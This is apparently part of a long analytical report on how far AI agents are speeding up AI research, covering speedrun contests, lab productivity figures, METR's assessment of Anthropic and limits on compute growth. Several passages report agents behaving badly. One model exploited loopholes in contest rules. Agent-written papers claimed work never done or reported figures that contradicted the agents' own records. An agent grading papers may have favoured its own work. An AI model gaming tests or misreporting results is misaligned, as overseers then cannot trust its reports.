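Jumps in the number of discoveries can sustain themselves when the discoveries are improvements to AI, because each generation of agents then helps make the next more capable. For this to continue without people, a small gain in the agents' capability must bring enough new improvements within reach to produce a larger gain in the next generation. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current ability, and it can stop if they reach a level where few are.

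The model leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers and the compute that experiments need. Its numbers are also rough. Cunningham and Shetty put the agents' contribution to a well-studied problem in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. They also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as "knocking off the easiest of the problems". Eight months later that was no longer true of mathematics, so the agents must have become able to solve much harder problems there.

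### The nanoGPT records

The nanoGPT speedrun shows in more detail which improvements people and agents have already found. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight graphics chips, and all the winning code is public. In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 records set since May 2024, which had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

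Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a new software library, made training about 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5. An agent that finds only shallow improvements could therefore still be very useful. But many of the early gains came from techniques that already existed elsewhere, and the supply of those shrinks as they are used. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a newly invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. A deep idea can also be far more useful outside the speedrun than in it. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, has since been used to train much larger models.

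Four of the 77 records credited AI agents, and METR rated all four shallow or moderate. Recent human records looked much the same, so the ratings don't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Each of the four had a human co-contributor, and nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed or what the successful ones had cost. One agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

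### What more spending buys

METR then measured the costs itself and, in July, proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement (METR, 2026). The agent is better value than the person only on budgets below this horizon, which would be about $440,000 in the apple-picking example.

METR estimated the cost of human progress on nanoGPT by interviewing two leading contributors and having an AI model judge how much work each record had taken. By this estimate, each 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then started from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for AI use and computing time over five days.

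GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4 per cent faster.

As spending rose into the thousands of dollars, the newer models kept finding improvements, but they had to double their spending for each roughly similar gain. An agent that had spent $1,000 would need about another $1,000 for its next gain and $2,000 for the one after that. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the best models' ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

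The diminishing returns are better established than the horizon, which depends heavily on how much a 1 per cent speed-up is assumed to cost people. If that cost is $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs.

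The study also left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a larger trial that included all three. The company ran 18 models 153 times on another version of the speedrun, in which agents reduce the number of training steps, mainly by changing the rule that adjusts the small model's parameters. The agents had no internet access and started at 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of the gap, Opus 4.8 39 per cent, and Fable 5 82 per cent.

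Fable 5 removed 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Its returns were clearly diminishing, but it was still improving after almost nine days. Prime Intellect continued only the more promising runs, so these figures show what a model can do at its best. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully, repeated borderline results, and returned to failed ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed.

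Agents have also set new records, which is harder than closing a gap that people have already closed. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 beat a human record of 2,990 steps by 60 steps. By August, people had lowered the human record to 2,600 steps, possibly with help from AI.

A contest to train an image classifier quickly also suggests that newer models can achieve more. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on the record, but Fable made training 7.6 per cent faster, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade its solution.

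### Questions without a score

In all these contests, an agent can measure whether it is improving. Research often begins without such a measure, and someone has to decide what to test and what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, but the agents couldn't see the original authors' findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model can handle. The authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

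Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use, and separate computing time for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with their computers, and began with hypotheses similar to the authors' own. But both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests too small to settle anything.

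The agents also used criticism poorly. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, so a lack of money does not explain the result. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

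Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted the model's help with AI research. Laboratories may also be able to make a lot of progress on problems that have a score, in which case failure at open-ended research would slow them down less.

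A larger trial in the natural sciences, which included newer models, had a similar result. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists for 15 unpublished research directions and the conditions that a good paper on each would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they had never done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records.

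Missing one condition was enough to fail a paper, so the zero doesn't show how close the agents came. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, almost twice as many as the next best agent. But it also graded the papers, and its grades may have been biased towards its own work. If its lead is real, honesty in reporting results is improving quickly. Even so, no agent could yet turn a scientist's idea into a finished paper that met the scientist's standard.

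### How much room is left

AI already feeds back into its own development, because some agents have improved the systems that train and run their successors. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. In an announcement that METR quotes, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

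Those two percentages also allow a rough estimate of the most that speeding up this kernel could save. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster saves about 19 per cent of its own running time. If that saving is 1 per cent of all training time, the kernel originally took up about 5 per cent. Even eliminating its running time would therefore have saved only about 5 per cent, which makes this a small example of a growth spurt. Algorithmic efficiency is usually estimated to triple each year, and to match that pace AI would need to find about 110 separate savings of 1 per cent a year.

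AlphaEvolve also found new ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in training a model. In a 2026 account, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of 54 matrix sizes and matched it for 38. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, its method needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from a 1969 algorithm. Applying the new method repeatedly to larger matrices lowers the exponent in the operation count from 2.807 to 2.792. The human record is far lower, at 2.371, but the comparison is a little unfair because the record methods are practical only for impossibly large matrices.

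In a later example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that a large model can check them all at once. OpenAI reported that the resulting improvements made generating text more than 15 per cent more efficient. A laboratory could therefore run more AI researchers on the same chips. But the gains from better guesses end once the guesses are nearly always right.

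*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) shows the limit on further gains more clearly. It describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap between an existing probe's error rate and the lowest possible one, so further work on the same problem can reduce the error rate by at most about the same amount.

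Whole training recipes probably have much more room for improvement than any single component. On nanoGPT, METR found that a 1 per cent speed-up took people about as much work when training took three minutes as when it took a minute and a half. In the Jones equation, this would mean that β was close to zero, so ideas hardly became harder to find while training speed doubled. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of human effort are rough. But if the finding is roughly right, the agents in METR's trial achieved so little because of their own limits, and more capable agents could find improvements they missed.

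## Records from inside AI laboratories

Public contests show what AI agents can do on a few problems that anyone may attempt. Inside a laboratory, the same agents have far more computing power and work on secret methods alongside the people who will train the next model. To learn how much the agents help, one would have to compare the speed of that research with its speed without AI. Nobody can observe the latter, so laboratories instead measure how much code AI writes, how much code goes into use, how productive the staff feel, how much of the research AI leads, and how fast the models improve. Each measure reflects the speed of research a little more directly than the one before.

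### Code written and code merged

Anthropic publishes the most figures of this kind. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions that month. This share measures who typed the code, and a person may still have chosen the task, broken it into steps and checked the result. The share also has little room left to rise, so it's a poor guide to whether AI's role is still growing.

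The amount of code is more informative, particularly code that engineers have merged into the company's shared programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what it does mean. The aim was to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. In the simplest version,

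uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

The calculated uplift is between 2.7 and 3 whether extra code is a good or poor substitute for a researcher's other work, such as thinking and discussion. If it's a poor substitute, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so producing eight times the code would have required coding to become about 23 times faster. If it's a good substitute, they would have spent more time coding, and a fivefold gain in speed would have been enough.

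The weaker assumption is that lines of code have kept their value. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, for an uplift of 1.6. People may also write more code because AI has made it more fun. Kwa considers each of these objections plausible but still puts the uplift from coding agents at around 2.5.

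The newest figure weakens the argument. According to Infobae, the same securities filing reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The 8-fold and 45-fold figures use different baselines, so they may not belong to one series. Even so, a jump of that size within a quarter is hard to explain unless the average line of code became less valuable or the company changed what it counts. Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 6.7 for a 45-fold increase. But at that level the result depends heavily on how well code substitutes for other work, and the same range of assumptions that gave 2.7 to 3 now gives about 4 to 12.

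### How productive people feel

A randomised trial can measure uplift without counting lines of code. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. AI made the tasks take 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR 2026).

The slowdown result is now out of date because the developers used much weaker tools than today's agents. METR tried to repeat the trial but could not establish how much AI now speeds developers up. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

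The developers in the trial also thought AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points, as METR noted when it published its May 2026 survey. This finding is still useful because most later figures for uplift are people's own estimates. The technical workers in that survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times in April, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. By October the figure for Anthropic's best internal model was about 12, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

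Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for better surveys, ideally with a third party interviewing employees who clearly understand the question. The wording of the question matters a great deal because someone who finishes a dashboard in an hour instead of four could honestly report a fourfold gain, even if nobody would have built the dashboard without AI.

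METR (2026) found similar faults in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it.

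Even an accurate productivity figure would overstate the effect on AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The speedup shrinks because engineering is only part of the labour, and labour is only one input to better algorithms. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and bigger training runs and more data account for the rest.

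Kwa's figure of 2.8 shrinks by the same reasoning. If labour has a 55 per cent weight in research, as in Tadepalli's model of Anthropic, algorithms improve 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. If algorithms supply 70 per cent of progress, models then improve only about 1.5 times as fast. This is why Anthropic could tell the public in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, even though its staff reported a fourfold gain.

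### How much of the research AI leads

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be too high if those models overrate Claude's role.

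The share of work that Claude leads is more relevant to the question than lines of code, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose that the tasks Claude now leads used to take up 26 per cent of the staff's time, and that supervising Claude takes none. The staff could then do about 1.35 times as much of everything else (1/0.74). The gain would be smaller if Claude had taken over the easiest tasks. It would be larger if Claude did its share much faster or better than people had, or if it also helped with the work that people still lead.

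AI's judgement seems to be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made by human researchers and by Claude in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is relevant to the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found in agents that had to decide for themselves what to investigate, although choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing the whole project.

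When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference", or running models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase shows that OpenAI found its coding agents worth much more compute than before, but not what the company got in return. Like the shift of training compute to RL, this increase can't be repeated.

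### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Of these measures, the pace of model improvement is closest to AI progress itself, and the best evidence on it is METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list, which includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model.

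METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR had the final say over the conclusions but could publish only as much of the evidence as Anthropic allowed.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models that Anthropic never released and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Brinsa calls the date when most employees got access to a model one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Someone who sees only public launches can miss a model that is already helping to build its successor.

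The resulting estimate of 1.9 times means that about two years of progress at the old pace took one year. Brinsa points out that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is spread. The estimate then ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark evidence alone is therefore compatible with almost no speed-up.

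When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, so the industry as a whole sped up less on this measure than Anthropic did. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. News stories that progress had "about doubled" are accurate if readers understand that this refers to one company's progress on well-specified tasks, and that the team was not unanimous. METR is uncertain how ability on these tasks relates to broader real-world ability.

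There is less evidence about the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80 per cent of it, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life".

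The redactions matter most here because they cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an outsider would need to check the 80 per cent figure. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help other laboratories go faster.

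METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. In the other direction, full automation of research may be closer than METR assumed.

Anthropic's own statements changed over the same months. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy sets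 a threshold at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. A company close to that threshold has an obvious interest in whether it reports a factor above or below two.

### A single step or a rising pace

A doubling of pace over a year could reflect a one-off jump in the scores, a lasting switch to a faster pace, or a pace that is still rising. The scores of Anthropic's newest internal models make a one-off jump less likely. But METR's method compares one average rate with another, so it can't distinguish a steady faster pace from a rising one.

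Anthropic's published estimates suggest the pace is rising. In April, the company said its acceleration was well short of double. In September, according to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5. METR's October figure was about two. However, these estimates come from different methods, and the differences between them are well within METR's uncertainty.

Cotra (2026) gives a stronger reason in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If ideas get harder to find, faster progress uses up the easy ones faster, so a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to hold its new pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

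In the Jones equation, the effect of a single boost to research effort fades quickly. Suppose that λ and β both equal 1, and that a laboratory's research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. If AI then doubles research effort once, algorithms at first improve twice as fast as before the boost, but a year later they improve only 1.2 times as fast. To keep the pace doubled, total research effort has to grow ninefold a year. If people and chips still supply a threefold increase, AI's contribution has to triple every year. So if progress has held at twice its old pace for most of a year, and neither hiring nor experimental compute grew faster to support it, AI's contribution has been growing.

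Cotra also estimates how large that contribution must be. Training compute did not grow faster, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times, to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour's uplift must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for the easy ideas already used up, Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10, close to the 12 in the staff poll.

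The agreement between the staff poll and Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the poll is very imprecise and Cotra's figure assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic instead expanded its experiments in step with its researchers' productivity, the uplift does not need to be squared, and an initial uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough. Anthropic has not published how much its experimental compute grew, which would show which case applies.

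### The 15 per cent test

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to judge whether feedback of this size could sustain itself. They rewrite the elasticity condition as a product of three numbers, which must exceed one:

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at one, since both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. For the last number they use the regression slope of 6.5 ECI points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The condition then holds if one extra ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

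To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had since reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading that uplift evenly over the 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. They therefore put current feedback below the threshold.

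Every number in this calculation is open to challenge, and some changes reverse the answer.

| Change to the calculation | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year | 7% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year, with the slope lowered to match | 13% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 5x a year | 23% | 9% |
| Staff were already 1.3 times as productive in early 2025 | 15% | 7% |
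| The true uplift is 2x | 15% | 4% |
| Labour is 55 per cent of research effort | 15% | 5% |
| The whole uplift came with the last eight points | 15% | 17% |

Faster algorithmic progress seems to change the result most easily, but the slope of 6.5 depends on how fast that progress is. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is that efficiency grows 10x a year, which would put the threshold below the estimated gain if the slope stayed at 6.5. However, the index has risen by about 15 points a year while training compute grew 5x a year. If efficiency also grew 10x a year, each e-fold increase in effective compute must have added only 15/(ln 5 + ln 10), or 3.8 points, and that slope returns the threshold to 13 per cent.

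Research effort has probably been growing faster than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding inference suggests this, but they kept the older figure because they don't know how much laboratories spend on each input and because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. The slope is also uncertain, because new algorithms may work well only in bigger training runs. If so, better algorithms alone would add less capability, and the threshold would be higher.

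The fourfold uplift is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also measures people's productivity, which is only part of research effort, and it is for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. All this suggests that the average gain per point was below 9 per cent.

But averages can hide a steep recent rise. Early coding agents may have added almost nothing, in which case the later points account for nearly all of the gain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, argue that each ECI point must recently have been adding a larger percentage to AI's effect on research than earlier points did. The self-reports don't clearly show this. The reported figure tripled between April and October, from 4 to 12. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic's models would have gained about 15 points in that time, so the tripling works out at 7 per cent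 per point, slightly less than the earlier average. However, the two polls asked different questions, and neither is reliable enough to contradict the argument.

METR's assessment gives another way to estimate the strength of feedback without relying on anybody's sense of their own productivity. If outside inputs keep growing steadily and the pace of progress has settled, the model of Cunningham and colleagues implies that

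new pace / old pace = 1 / (1 − f)

where f is the strength of the feedback as a share of the self-sustaining threshold. Feedback at half the threshold doubles the pace, and feedback at two-thirds of the threshold triples it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times therefore corresponds to between a quarter and two-thirds of the threshold, or roughly 4 to 10 per cent per ECI point. Lifland and colleagues put the part of the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times, which gives about 6 per cent.

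These figures fit the 9 per cent estimate surprisingly well, but they can't rule out self-sustaining feedback. The formula assumes that the pace has settled, and a settled pace always implies feedback below the threshold. If Anthropic's progress is still speeding up, the pace had not settled in October 2026, and the feedback is stronger than the formula suggests. Data showing whether the pace kept rising after October would therefore be the most useful.

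### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would replace their guesses, and three items matter most. Laboratories could publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, or at least the training compute of their models since 2024, so that others could estimate that growth. They could also report how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances came from AI.

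The breakdown of spending would help settle the disagreement over Anthropic. If experimental compute grew no faster than before, Cotra's large uplift becomes more likely. If it grew much faster, compute explains more of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues. An outside evaluator can verify such figures only if the company cooperates. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew from that part of the work midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

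Some useful figures would take very little effort to collect. A laboratory could report the share of their time its researchers now spend coding. If that share has fallen sharply, other work has become the bottleneck and a different version of Kwa's formula is needed. The laboratory could also take samples of code written before and after its researchers began using AI, have a model delete every line that doesn't affect what the program does, and compare what is left. This would measure how much wordier, if at all, the code has become, which is now disputed.

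Surveys could also improve. METR recommends larger samples, more finely graded answers and more neutral framing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If most managers said that extra researchers would help little without extra chips, that would suggest that a shortage of chips will soon limit AI labour too, though managers' guesses are no substitute for an experiment.

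Measuring the number missing from the 15 per cent test requires a separate trial. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials that measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A laboratory could run one whenever it finishes a new model, by giving the model to half its research teams a month before the others and keeping experimental compute the same for all teams. If the new model scores five points higher than the old one, the teams that have it should produce about 2.2 times as much research as the rest if the gain is at the self-sustaining threshold, and about 1.5 times as much if the gain is 9 per cent per point. A month is a short time for judging research, and results would vary a great deal between teams, so the laboratory would need to repeat the trial with several models. Repeating it would also show whether the gain per point was rising, and the company could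 publish the gain without revealing how it trains its models.

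## How long rapid progress could last under each pattern

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, but this doesn't show how long that pace can last. If it depends on growing compute, the limits are power, chips, construction times and money, and analysts can estimate roughly when they will be reached. If it depends on AI improving AI, the limit is how much more software improvements can get out of the chips a laboratory already has, and nobody knows how much that is.

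### When compute growth could slow

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest existing models. They would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and gigawatts of power.

Construction has roughly kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Training runs have also become about 1.4x longer each year, and together these increases nearly match the 5x yearly growth in training compute. But runs can't keep getting longer, because a model that took years to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

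The leading laboratories have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. With four or five laboratories competing for the same chips, that point would come sooner.

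To sustain 4x annual growth from then on, the industry would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even allowing for better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 1 per cent of the world economy or 3 per cent of the American one. If it doubled every year, it would equal today's US economy in about five years. Growth in spending must therefore slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when spending growth slows, since even constant spending would add chips every year and laboratories could still train new models.

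Construction times may slow growth earlier. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that larger projects depend on things that take longer to build.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
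| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

One rough estimate is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times mean slower growth. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

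The slowdown had not started by the spring of 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. But OpenAI has only just reached the scale at which Edelman and Ho expected power plants and chip factories to become the constraint, so it is too early to judge their forecast.

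Money could also run short. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck and cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost nearly $7 trillion to meet. The five large technology companies that pay for much of the construction were on course to be spending more on it by the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses bring in, so they will depend more on borrowing.

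The McKinsey figure implies a slowdown even if investors supply all the money. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Going from 30 to 156 gigawatts in five years means growing 1.4x a year. Better chips increased OpenAI's compute per gigawatt by about 1.3x a year. If the whole industry did as well, the world's AI compute would grow a little under 2x a year, compared with about 3x in 2025.

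### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned slower compute growth into later dates for particular time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better algorithms come only from more experimental compute. With steady growth, the Jones equation then makes algorithmic efficiency grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

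growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from one per cent more training compute. Both growth rates are continuous.

OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since the late 2010s, so γ · (1 + λ/β) is about one. Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3x a year. If the exponential growth rate of compute halved, from 3.3x to 1.8x a year, horizons would double every 14 months.

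The formula holds only if γ stays constant as compute grows. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share the same algorithms. A single value of γ fitted both families well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, although the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At an 80 per cent success rate, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the levelling off is real, the delays are much longer, and even a one-week horizon is delayed by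 seven years instead of two.

This model is the clearest available account of rapid progress driven by limited inputs, but it rules out AI improving AI by assuming that algorithms improve only through experimental compute. Under that assumption, a million AI researchers would make no difference. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent, instead of 50.

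Progress since then also fits the formula poorly. If horizons now double every four months, as some estimates suggest, the formula implies that research compute has been growing 8x a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. Either something other than compute has been adding to progress, or γ has risen.

Faster progress also shortens the delay. METR's data showed a model with a 17-hour horizon in April 2026. A month is about 166 working hours, so reaching a one-month horizon would take only 3.3 more doublings. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, that would happen around March 2028, roughly when OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow. The 50 per cent milestone could therefore avoid most of the delay, although METR's measurement at 17 hours is rough. The 80 per cent milestone is much further off and more vulnerable to delay.

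### How far software could go alone

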